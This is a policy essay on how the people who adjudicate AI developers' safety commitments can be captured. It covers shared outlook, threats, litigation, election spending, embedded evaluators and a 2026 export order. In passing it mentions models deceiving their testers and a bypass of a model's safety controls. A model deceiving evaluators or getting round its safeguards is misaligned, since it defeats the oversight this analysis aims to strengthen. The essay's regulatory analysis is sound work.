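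Group identity affects trust even when the groups are arbitrary. In a Swiss army training program, officers trusted members of their own platoon more than those in other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. A regulator who went to the same law school as a bank's lawyer, or who can imagine having her job, may trust her for similar reasons.

Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the question at hand. In one experiment, people offered more money to players labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. By the 1990s finance had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel laureates. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model could still see which famous economists endorsed the approach.

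Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially people they will see again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Regulated firms benefit because they meet regulators repeatedly. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator said that over 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

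Cultural capture is a narrower idea than bias. An adjudicator who dislikes long trials may be biased toward clearing developers, but the developers did not cause that bias. Cultural capture also differs from persuasion, which works through the content of an argument and should be equally convincing from a stranger. An official who hopes for a job could change sides for a better offer. But Kwak points out that people who have absorbed an industry's outlook find it hard to see where their views came from, so neither a better offer nor a good counterargument easily changes their minds.

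Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a developer broke its promise. An engineer at the company then says that the missing safeguard was unnecessary. The adjudicator assumes an engineer would say this 90 percent of the time if the developer had kept its promise. If the engineer is a stranger, the adjudicator might assume he would say it 75 percent of the time if the developer had broken its promise, so the probability of a breach falls only to 56 percent. If the engineer is a trusted friend, the adjudicator might assume 30 percent instead of 75, and the probability falls to 33 percent. An adjudicator who finds a breach only when its probability is above 50 percent would therefore rule against the developer if the engineer is a stranger and clear it if he is a friend.

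The friend may deserve the extra trust, since knowing people is one way of learning who is honest, and this makes cultural capture very hard to prove. The hypothetical Ames, who sincerely accepted a developer's reading of an ambiguous clause, seemed to be the only one of the three officials who was not captured. But Ames might have found the same reading much less natural if an unknown company had proposed it, and might not realize this. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural influence decided an outcome, because a person's belief always has several possible explanations.

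Experiments that would isolate the cause are rarely practical in real regulation, but researchers could run them with mock cases. They could give adjudicators identical technical memos, randomly attributed to a respected developer or an obscure one, and see whether the name changed their judgments.

### Sympathetic inspectors, ordinary enforcement

Nursing home inspectors, like breach adjudicators, judge whether a particular operator has met its obligations. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied inspectors in Australia and found that "capture" was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification and sympathy were associated with wanting a future job in the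 industry, not with having worked in it before.

However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' career histories and hopes explained much of how tough they were in practice. Detailed standards or watchful colleagues may have left little room for sympathy, or the measures may have been too crude to detect its effect. Either way, a survey showing that an adjudicator likes AI developers would be weak evidence that the adjudicator lets them off. Cultural capture could still be worse in AI, because the head of a frontier developer has much more prestige than a nursing home manager.

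Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This could make an office more lenient even if no inspector's views change. If an office hires tough and lenient inspectors in equal numbers, and each year 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the lenient ones leave, it will eventually have two lenient inspectors for every tough one.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, measured identification more directly by surveying 254 people at the two Dutch financial supervisory bodies. They asked, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, by 0.18 standard deviations for every 6.4 years. Those who identified more with finance had lower job performance scores, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard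 deviation of identification. Multiplying the two estimates implies that an extra 6.4 years in finance would lower performance through identification by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

The performance scores are also a poor measure of capture. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers asked supervisors how their bosses would rate them on tasks such as completing assigned duties. A supervisor could complete every duty and still be too easy on banks. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, the correlation between identification and performance was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

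More encouragingly, identifying with finance had no clear link to performance among supervisors who also identified strongly with their own profession. If that holds for AI, an evaluator who identifies with a developer's engineers might still do her job well, provided she also identifies strongly with her own profession.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The closest evidence on adjudicators comes from American judges. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of federal judges attended an intensive economics course founded by the law professor Henry Manne. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the same judges' decisions before and after the course and found that they later used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences.

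An earlier draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) estimated that votes against labor and environmental agencies rose by about 10 percentage points after judges took the course. With different statistical controls, the figure ranged from 9 to 17 points. Federal appeals courts assign cases to three-judge panels more or less at random, so the judges could not have picked cases that suited their new views. They did choose to attend, and some might have signed up because their views were already changing. But the course admitted judges first come, first served, and the draft found no sign that their votes had begun to turn against agencies beforehand.

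Business interests and conservative foundations paid for most of the course, which makes it look like an attempt at cultural capture. The lecturers included the liberal Paul Samuelson as well as Milton Friedman, though one regular participant recalled that the organizers limited liberal economists to harmless topics.

A more favorable view is that the course was simply education. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences* argues that the course helped judges follow technical evidence, and notes that Ruth Bader Ginsburg credited it with making regression analysis less mysterious. The study has no independent measure of the correct result, so it cannot determine whether the judges' rulings got better or worse. If judges had deferred too much to agencies, the course may have corrected that.

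It is also hard to separate the influence of the ideas from that of the company the judges kept. *How economics retreats made a strong impression on federal judges* (Guo, 2022) describes a 1982 session at which Ginsburg and 18 other federal judges spent two weeks at an island resort near Miami. But the harsher sentences suggest that much of the influence came from the ideas. The course taught that severe punishment deters crime, and its corporate donors had no obvious interest in longer prison terms. *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao, 2020) found that judges' skill in economic reasoning also depended on whether their law schools had a large law-and-economics faculty. This too suggests that teaching matters, although students already drawn to economics may have chosen those schools.

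According to the draft, judges who had never attended also used more economic language after sitting on a panel with someone who had. If influence spread this way in an AI adjudicator's office, screening each official for personal ties to developers would miss outlooks picked up from colleagues.

An AI developer could offer state lawyers a similar course on how frontier models work, and many of them would need it. An accurate course might make them more forgiving of a skipped safety test if it focused on how unreliable such tests are, or less forgiving if it focused on models deceiving their testers. A public agency could pay for the course and have both developers and their critics teach each topic. The Manne program apparently avoided such pairings.

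### Friends, critics and shared alarm

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they oversee and mix with them socially, where the industry has prestige and an admirable purpose, and where the issues are technical. Frontier AI fits this description unusually well. Many evaluators and developers' safety staff have similar training, worry about the same dangers and have worked at the same organizations.

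Leicht, a writer on AI policy, treated this closeness as an advantage in September 2026, when he argued for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. He joked that if government security experts sat down with a developer's safety team, the team would leave. Outside evaluators, he argued, already know the staff and can tell when staff are joking. He acknowledged that this familiarity also makes evaluators less likely to be adversarial. He thinks the problem is worse while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, but he expects some risk of "social capture" to remain even if the government requires companies to admit them.

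Adjudicators are most likely to be lenient toward a developer that seems to mean well. Suppose two developers each release a model without running a test they had promised. The adjudicator knows that one company's safety team worked through the night on other tests, but she has never met the other company's staff. She may see the first company's omission as an understandable lapse and the second's as negligence. Good intentions might justify a smaller penalty, but they have no bearing on whether the company ran the test.

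Shared beliefs can also make an adjudicator stricter. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who want to protect the environment. Some critics accuse the agency of being captured by environmental groups. An AI adjudicator might likewise attract people who fear that AI could kill everyone. They would worry more about missing a breach, so they would find one on weaker evidence, but an official who regards such fears as science fiction may see a missing safety test as a paperwork error.

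Evaluators and developers' employees may both be alarmed about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed a California bill in December that would impose much stricter oversight on their employers. Their support suggests that some evaluators and developers' employees share an outlook, but it is hardly evidence that they want leniency.

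An adjudicator can also be lenient with some developers and strict with others. Suppose she requires a 60 percent probability of breach for a developer whose staff she admires and only 30 percent for one she considers reckless. If the evidence puts the probability at 45 percent for each, she will clear the admired developer and find the other in breach. Her overall rate of findings could hide this difference, as it could with officials who favor a future employer.

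### The ASSURE Act's embedded evaluators

The bill those employees welcomed would place outside evaluators at the largest developers. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on December 7, 2026, as AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would strengthen SB 53, partly by making developers report incidents like the summer's break-ins within 24 hours. The bill's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026), describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) calls them third-party auditors, which suggests that they would come from outside both the state government and the companies.

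If the state assigns evaluators, developers cannot shop around for a friendly one, which the FRONTIER Act would let them do. The summary does not cover how the state would select evaluators, who would pay them or which conflicts of interest would disqualify them. For cultural capture, selection may matter more than pay, because an evaluator on a state salary could still have spent years working alongside the people she watches. The list of qualified organizations would be short at first. Leicht considers METR the closest to ready for the whole job and thinks Apollo Research is making progress toward that.

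The groups behind the bill are not obviously close to developers. One co-sponsor is Encode, whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's claim that its safety framework was ambiguous. According to Mowshowitz, another is the state's Department of Justice, which is suing OpenAI. If evaluators came mainly from such groups, developers might reasonably worry that the evaluators would be hostile rather than lenient.

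Regulators often station a team permanently at a large bank, and the team's members can come to identify with the bank they oversee. Kwak illustrates this with a story from 2010, when staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited one such bank. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator. This is only an anecdote, and the person may just have meant that they worked in the same building, but they apparently found it more natural to distinguish bankers from visitors than bankers from regulators.

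California has time to settle the details because the legislature has only just received the bill. Johnson (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

### Moving the inspectors around

The closest precedent for the evaluators is the resident inspector at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own employees at plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They are not allowed to own shares in the companies they oversee, and the commission's long-standing policy normally limits them to seven years at one site to keep them objective. The commission pays them, although it recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry.

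Rotation probably reduces cultural capture more among nuclear inspectors than it would among AI evaluators. Nuclear plants are scattered across the country, so an inspector who changes plants usually moves away from their neighbors. But several leading AI developers have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic might keep the same friends. Offshore drilling inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had a similar problem. Kwak quotes an employee of their agency who said that almost all of them had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns. Assigning them to different platforms would not have removed those ties.

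Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotation works because they concluded that supervisors' identification with finance did not depend on how long they had been supervisors. But their regressions show that identification increased by a modest, statistically significant 0.14 standard deviations for every 5.7 years in the job. Their survey also did not measure how long supervisors had dealt with a particular bank, which is what rotation limits.

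Frequent rotation wastes expertise. If an evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, a two-year posting leaves 21 months for informed work, while a six-month posting leaves three. Two evaluators with staggered two-year postings would be a reasonable compromise, because a newcomer would arrive each year while someone who knew the company remained. The newcomer would also be well placed to question why others had stopped worrying about a problem.

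A stronger professional identity might also help, if the Dutch result applies here. But AI evaluation is a very new profession that overlaps heavily with developers' safety teams. Recruiting some evaluators from aviation or nuclear inspection would make it more distinct. These recruits would know less about AI, but they would have more practice at failing inspections of companies whose staff they get along with.

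### Mixed panels and separate deciders

Choosing panel members from different backgrounds can limit the effect of a shared outlook. Suppose three adjudicators vote independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of finding a breach in a close case. The panel will then find a breach by majority about 57 percent of the time. If a shared outlook lowers each member's chance by 10 percentage points, about the size of the shift among the judges, the panel's chance falls to 43 percent. If only one member has that outlook, the panel's chance falls only to 53 percent. These figures understate the danger if members influence one another, as the judges seem to have done.

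Such a panel might include an AI engineer, a lawyer and a safety investigator from another industry. A panel of three AI researchers from different organizations could look diverse while sharing the same teachers, friends and assumptions. Outsiders, however, may defer to the only member who understands the logs. Kwak suggests making officials confront the arguments against their own view, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate. In one experiment he cites, making both sides of a lawsuit list the weaknesses in their own cases eliminated their self-serving bias. A breach panel could assign one member to write the best case against its provisional decision, whether or not it found a breach.

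He also discusses giving an independent group full access to the regulatory process and the right to bring enforcement cases itself. SB 53 gives watchdogs no such right. If it did, a friendly relationship between a developer and the attorney general's office could no longer stop a case. But a watchdog with a grudge could bring weak cases, so a court should still decide whether a developer violated the law.

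Separating the people who inspect from those who decide would let evaluators stay on good terms with engineers while someone else makes the unpopular decision. Nuclear regulation works partly this way. Resident inspectors report problems, and regional and headquarters staff help decide how serious the important ones are. AB 1 seems to make a similar division, since California's Office of Emergency Services, not the evaluators, would have the power to issue emergency orders.

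The adjudicator would see the company mostly through the evaluator's reports. An evaluator who likes the engineers might write that a test was unfinished at launch, while a stranger might write that the company launched without completing a test it had promised. Both would be true, but the second would sound much more like a breach. The adjudicator should therefore get the underlying records along with the report. In some cases it should also ask for a separate account from an evaluator who has never worked at that company and has not read the first report.

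## Threats, retaliation and the reluctance to find a breach

An adjudicator who has all the records, has no friends at the developer and doesn't want to work there may still be afraid to rule against it. The developer can appeal, sue, oppose the adjudicator's reappointment or tell reporters that the ruling was incompetent. Most of this is legal, and none of it requires giving the adjudicator anything.

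### Threats in place of bribes

Most economic models of influence assume that interest groups offer rewards. Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, modeled a group that can only punish. Without the group, their policymaker's desire for re-election is enough to produce good policy in all circumstances. When the group can harass the policymaker, good policy results in only some circumstances, so even honest and able officials may make bad decisions. An adjudicator facing such threats might rule against a developer for a flagrant breach but overlook a modest one.

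A successful threat is cheaper than a successful bribe, because the developer never has to carry it out. But the adjudicator has to believe that the developer would. A lawsuit, for example, would cost the developer money and might gain it little once the ruling is public. A developer that expects to face the same adjudicator again has more reason to follow through, because it wants her to fear retaliation in later cases.

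Threats can also make bribes cheaper. In *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead"), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) let groups use both bribes and threats. Suppose presenting proof of a breach is worth $200,000 to an adjudicator's career, and the developer must spend five dollars to give her one dollar of value, as in the earlier collusion example. Her silence then costs the developer $1 million. If she also expects a ruling to bring lawsuits and bad press that would cost her $150,000, a favor worth $50,000 to her is enough, and the developer pays only $250,000. If the expected punishment exceeds $200,000, the developer need not pay at all.

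Retaliation also makes public office less rewarding, so able people with other options are more likely to stay away. An evaluator who could earn $1.2 million at a developer already has little reason to accept a $180,000 salary from the state, and the prospect of lawsuits makes the job even less attractive.

Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should make pressure more costly to apply and should give officials "rents", meaning rewards above what they could get elsewhere. They add that voters might rationally ignore hostile stories about an official's private life. Higher pay works in their model because good decisions help the policymaker keep the job. It could backfire on an adjudicator who risks dismissal for a correct ruling, because she would have more to lose.

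### Regulators who avoid complaints

Public criticism may be the only threat a developer needs. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modeled a regulator who wants to make the right decision but also wants future employers or fellow professionals to think she is capable. A utility's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the utility knows which. The regulator gets a clue about the costs, which is more reliable if she is capable. She can be tough, by reviewing the utility's prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. Toughness is right only when costs are low. The utility complains if she is wrongly tough but keeps quiet if she is wrongly generous.

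Some invented numbers show why this matters. Half of all regulators are able and read the clue correctly 90 percent of the time, while the rest manage 60 percent. If everyone follows the clue, a tough decision that turns out right raises observers' estimate that the regulator is able from 50 to 60 percent. One that turns out wrong cuts it to 20 percent. A generous decision leaves the estimate at 50 percent, because nobody learns whether it was right. The average estimate after a tough decision is therefore

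- 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent for an able regulator
- 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent for a less able one.

The able regulator gains by being tough, but the less able one does better to hide her lack of ability by being generous. She won't always be generous, because if only able regulators were tough, observers would take toughness as proof of ability and she would want to be tough too. In Leaver's equilibrium she follows the clue some of the time and is otherwise generous. She becomes more generous the more she cares about her reputation.

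The bias disappears if observers also learn whether generous decisions were right. A less able regulator who ignored a clue to be tough would then expect an estimate of 36 percent, lower than the 44 percent she would get by following it.

Leaver tested the theory on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990. State commissioners served fixed terms, mostly of four or six years. Leaver predicted that longer terms would bring more price reviews when costs were falling, because a commissioner would have more time to enjoy having done the job well before her next employer's opinion mattered. Under a bribery theory, longer terms would bring fewer reviews, because the firm and the commissioner would have more time to build trust.

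The results fit Leaver's prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of a review in a given year. The difference was 12 points at the low end of her cost measure and zero at the high end. Each extra year was also associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower. In five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57 to 25 percent. The comparison between the two groups is only weakly significant.

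The records did not consistently show whether the utility or the commission had asked for a review, so Leaver counted both kinds and adjusted for factors that might lead a utility to ask. Her test also rules out bribery better than it rules out the revolving door. Hilton, who coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972, thought regulators pacified firms in the hope of getting jobs in the industry, and a shorter term in office would strengthen that motive too. Leaver set this explanation aside because laws had largely prevented such moves by the time she wrote, but no such laws cover most people who evaluate AI models.

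### An adjudicator who fears only exposed mistakes

Even a very able adjudicator may avoid finding breaches if her mistakes come to light unevenly. In this example, any breach finding costs her 10 units in litigation. A false breach costs her a further 50 and always surfaces, because the developer will make sure of it. A missed breach also costs 50, but only if it surfaces, which happens one time in ten. If p is the probability of a breach, clearing the developer has an expected cost of 5p, and she declares a breach only if

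5p > 50(1 − p) + 10.

This simplifies to 55p > 60, which no probability satisfies. Even with conclusive proof, she would expect to lose 10 by declaring the breach and 5 by staying silent. She will declare a breach only if missed breaches surface more than one time in five.

| Share of missed breaches that surface | Threshold with litigation cost | Threshold if someone else pays for litigation |
|---|---|---|
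| One in ten | Never declares | 91% |
| Half | 80% | 67% |
| All | 60% | 50% |

Real adjudicators regret their errors, whether or not anyone exposes them. If that regret added 20 to her loss from each error, the adjudicator in this example would declare a breach whenever she thought one more than 84 percent likely, even if only one missed breach in ten surfaced. That threshold is still far above the 50 percent that would suit a public harmed equally by the two errors.

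Reluctance to find a breach counts as capture if a developer fights every case to discourage the next one, but not if the courts are merely slow and expensive.

### Why a developer might overspend on an appeal

Although California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, a developer could save money by spending $20 million to fight a single violation. If its reputation for fighting deterred five later cases, each of which would have cost it $30 million in legal fees and lost business, it would save $130 million overall. The attorney general's office, by contrast, has a reason to avoid a long fight, because it leaves the office's lawyers less time for every other kind of case.

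On appeal, a developer may get a correct finding officially declared a mistake. A court may overturn it because the framework was ambiguous or the office made a procedural error, even if the developer did what the complaint alleged. In the example, suppose courts overturn 20 percent of correct findings and each reversal harms the adjudicator as much as a false finding of breach. If half of missed breaches surface, her threshold for finding a breach rises from 80 to 92 percent.

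Developers still need appeals, because a false finding could do them serious damage. But complainants in California have no similar way to challenge the attorney general's decision not to bring a case. An adjudicator who worries about reversal can therefore avoid it by doing nothing.

### Election money and subpoenas

California's attorney general is elected, so a developer or its investors could also spend money to unseat one. AI interests have already spent money against a legislator, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a subsidiary of Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him. Leading the Future's funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Bores warned that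 the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Leading the Future said that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million in support of Bores, and an Anthropic investor pledged another $3.5 million. A legislator watching the race might conclude that regulating AI attracts wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents, which weakens the threat to legislators. Such support wouldn't solve the problem for an adjudicator, because an attorney general who survived one developer's campaign with another developer's money would have trouble judging either of them impartially.

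Opposing a politician over a law is also ordinary democratic politics. It is more worrying when the target decides individual cases, because voters can't easily tell whether an attorney general dropped a complaint for lack of evidence or out of fear.

Pressure can also stop a complaint before an adjudicator sees it. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that at least seven received subpoenas and that some of them, along with legal experts, saw a campaign of intimidation. One recipient was Encode, which later co-sponsored the ASSURE Act. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a second subpoena addressed to him personally. Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my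 professional life" in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, however, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, The Decoder reported. He described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure. If a competitor had secretly paid for the criticism, OpenAI would have had a legitimate interest in proving it. But OpenAI also demanded that the Midas Project, which says it has never taken Musk's money, hand over its communications with journalists, which a search for Musk's funding would not seem to require.

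Both groups continued to criticize OpenAI after the subpoenas. The Midas Project filed its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex the following February, and Calvin publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework. But the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers had refused to cover his organization because of news about its subpoena. A small nonprofit could reasonably decide that its next complaint was not worth the risk, and outsiders would not know it had considered one.

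### The June order against Anthropic

Governments can also threaten adjudicators, either to protect a developer they favor or to punish one they dislike, so their pressure can lead to false findings of breach as well as missed breaches. The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a safety decision from retaliation, although it was an export control and not a finding of breach.

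Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The next day, a well-known figure claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised similar concerns with the White House on June 11. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for its feedback.

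Late on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The administration said it had issued the order reluctantly. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a White House official who called the controls "a last resort". According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the order was unrelated to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear about AI. Lawrence (2026) reported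 in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Officials were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House told Axios it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspicions about Chinese access were part of the reason for the order.

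Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood the problem to be a narrow bypass that essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It had seen the method find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

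An outside tester could have checked the central technical claim by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same code. If both models found the same flaws, the bypass alone would not justify restricting only Anthropic. Chinese access to Mythos could have justified that restriction, but Anthropic could hardly respond to a concern that was not in the letter.

Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" (*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight*, 2026). Later events only partly fit that view. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was deciding which organizations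 could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The government restricted OpenAI as well, which makes a vendetta against Anthropic less likely. But it had not published its framework for reviewing models when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October. Without published rules, outsiders cannot check whether the government is treating the two companies alike.

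### Could a White House agency be trusted?

Whoever can dismiss an adjudicator can influence her without giving an order. The adjudicator in the earlier example, whose errors are all exposed, has a threshold of 60 percent. If displeasing the president carries a further penalty of 30, her threshold rises to 90 percent for a developer he favors and falls to 30 percent for one he dislikes. If the evidence puts the probability of a breach at 50 percent for both, she will clear the favored developer and find the other in breach.

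The legal scholar Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that this problem now affects every plausible federal AI regulator. He writes that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He applies this to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block releases, and the Treasury's version of FINRA. He thinks the developers want rules but fear the regulator.

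Gadinis would copy the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up the board's predecessor in 1973 and controlled it until the SEC made reform a condition of recognizing its rules. Since 2001 the board's members have worked full time, given up their ties to firms and drawn salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it.

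That would make it harder for a president or a developer to rewrite the standards, but it would do less to protect a finding that a developer had breached them. Accounting boards write rules, but in the United States the SEC and the courts punish companies that break them. If an AI standards board worked the same way, an official whom the president could dismiss might still decide which developers to pursue. Supporters of presidential control can also argue that voters need someone to hold responsible, and that an adjudicator whom no elected official can remove might gradually come to favor industry without being corrected.

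State adjudicators, such as California's attorney general, have the advantage that a president cannot dismiss them. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of that advantage by limiting state safety laws and placing verification under a federal official.

### Protecting an adjudicator who rules against a developer

Fixed terms can protect an adjudicator only if nobody can end them early. For federal officials, *Slaughter* seems to have made that protection much weaker, but states and private bodies could still provide it. Leaver's formula gives some idea of how much a term's length matters. With an annual discount rate of i and a term of T years, the weight on reputation, relative to doing the job well, is

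δ = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1).

At a 10 percent discount rate, lengthening a term from five years to ten cuts this weight from 1.30 to 0.54. Making the term non-renewable would remove the fear of losing reappointment. Leaver also recommends appointing fewer mid-career professionals, who care most about their next job, but frontier AI has few experts close to retirement to appoint instead.

Legal indemnity, a promise to pay an adjudicator's legal costs and any damages, would remove part of the litigation cost in the table above. Public officials already have considerable immunity for official decisions, but a private verifier may have much less if its own client sues it for defamation or revealing secrets. The indemnity should cover honest mistakes but not bribery, so that it doesn't protect corrupt adjudicators. It would not prevent bad press or reduce the staff time a lawsuit takes.

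Secure funding would help protect staff time. A legislature could set a levy on developers by formula for several years, so that no developer or politician angered by a ruling could cut the budget. A separate reserve for major cases would let an office survive a long appeal without abandoning its other work. The office should not keep the fines it collects, because it would then profit from false findings. A voluntary body would have more trouble securing its funding. If one member paid 30 percent of the budget, that member's threat to resign would put 30 percent of the staff at risk.

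These protections don't expose missed breaches. A duty to publish a written decision on every complaint would help, because an adjudicator could no longer clear a developer by staying silent. A decision on the first GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, for example, would have shown whether anyone had examined the evidence of the model's autonomy. The office could delay publication during an investigation and withhold trade secrets. It would also need a quick way to dismiss frivolous complaints, or rivals could use them to overwhelm it.

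Written reasons are of limited use if the adjudicator never obtained the important logs, so an independent panel could reopen a random sample of cleared cases. If the panel reexamined 40 percent of them and caught every missed breach in that sample, the share of missed breaches that surfaced would rise from 10 to 46 percent. The adjudicator who would never declare a breach would then declare one when the probability of a breach was above 82 percent.

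Complainants could also have the right to ask a court to review a refusal to act. US courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they should not review a federal agency's decision not to enforce, partly because agencies must choose how to use limited resources. That reason is much weaker for a body that hears a handful of serious complaints a year. If clearing a developer carried the same litigation cost as finding a breach, the two costs would cancel, and the thresholds would fall to those in the table's last column.

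But a wealthy rival could use the same right to harass an adjudicator into a false finding. The court should therefore be able to require a proper investigation and a reasoned decision, but not a finding of breach.

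## Which channels most threaten a breach adjudicator

Every protection for an adjudicator means spending money or losing expertise, and some protections weaken others, so the body's designers have to decide which channels to close first. Nobody appears to have measured how the channels compare in breach cases, so any ranking has to rest on argument and on evidence from fields such as banking, patents and pollution control.

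### Four criteria and a first ranking

A channel is especially dangerous to a breach adjudicator if it can change a single finding, it gets stronger as the penalty rises, outsiders would not notice it, and no known safeguard works well against it. The table scores each channel on these criteria from 0 (little danger) to 2 (great danger).

| Channel | Can change one finding | Grows with the penalty | Escapes notice | Lacks a working safeguard | Total |
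|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret favors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Dependence on the developer's information | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Threats and retaliation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Developer chooses or pays the adjudicator | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Hope of a future job | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Shared outlook and personal ties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lobbying over the law | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Lobbying scores lowest on the first criterion because it can rarely rescue a developer whose case is already under way, although it affects every future case. Friendship and admiration score 1 because they sway close cases more easily than clear ones.

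A developer with a $100 million bond at stake will pay more for silence, fight harder in court and search longer for a lenient arbitrator than one facing a $1 million fine. It also has more reason to withhold logs. The size of the penalty has no effect on how likable its engineers are or on logs it lost by accident.

Outsiders can see lawsuits, contracts and career moves, but they cannot see when an official drops a complaint for fear of being sued, and they will rarely learn of favors or missing logs.

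The remedy for capture through the choice and payment of judges is the best tested, because it was studied in a randomized experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat. The evidence for access rights, fixed terms and cooling-off periods is weaker. Rotation and mixed panels are the usual remedies for a shared outlook, but there is little evidence that either changes decisions.

### Where the scores mislead

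The scores leave out how often each channel operates. Suppose developers broke their promises in 100 cases. If a secret favor occurs in one case and always works, it causes one missed breach. If important records are missing in 50 cases and their absence hides the breach in a fifth of those, the adjudicator misses ten. These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to rank missing information above favors, because a favor requires an official willing to break the law, while information can go missing even when everyone is honest.

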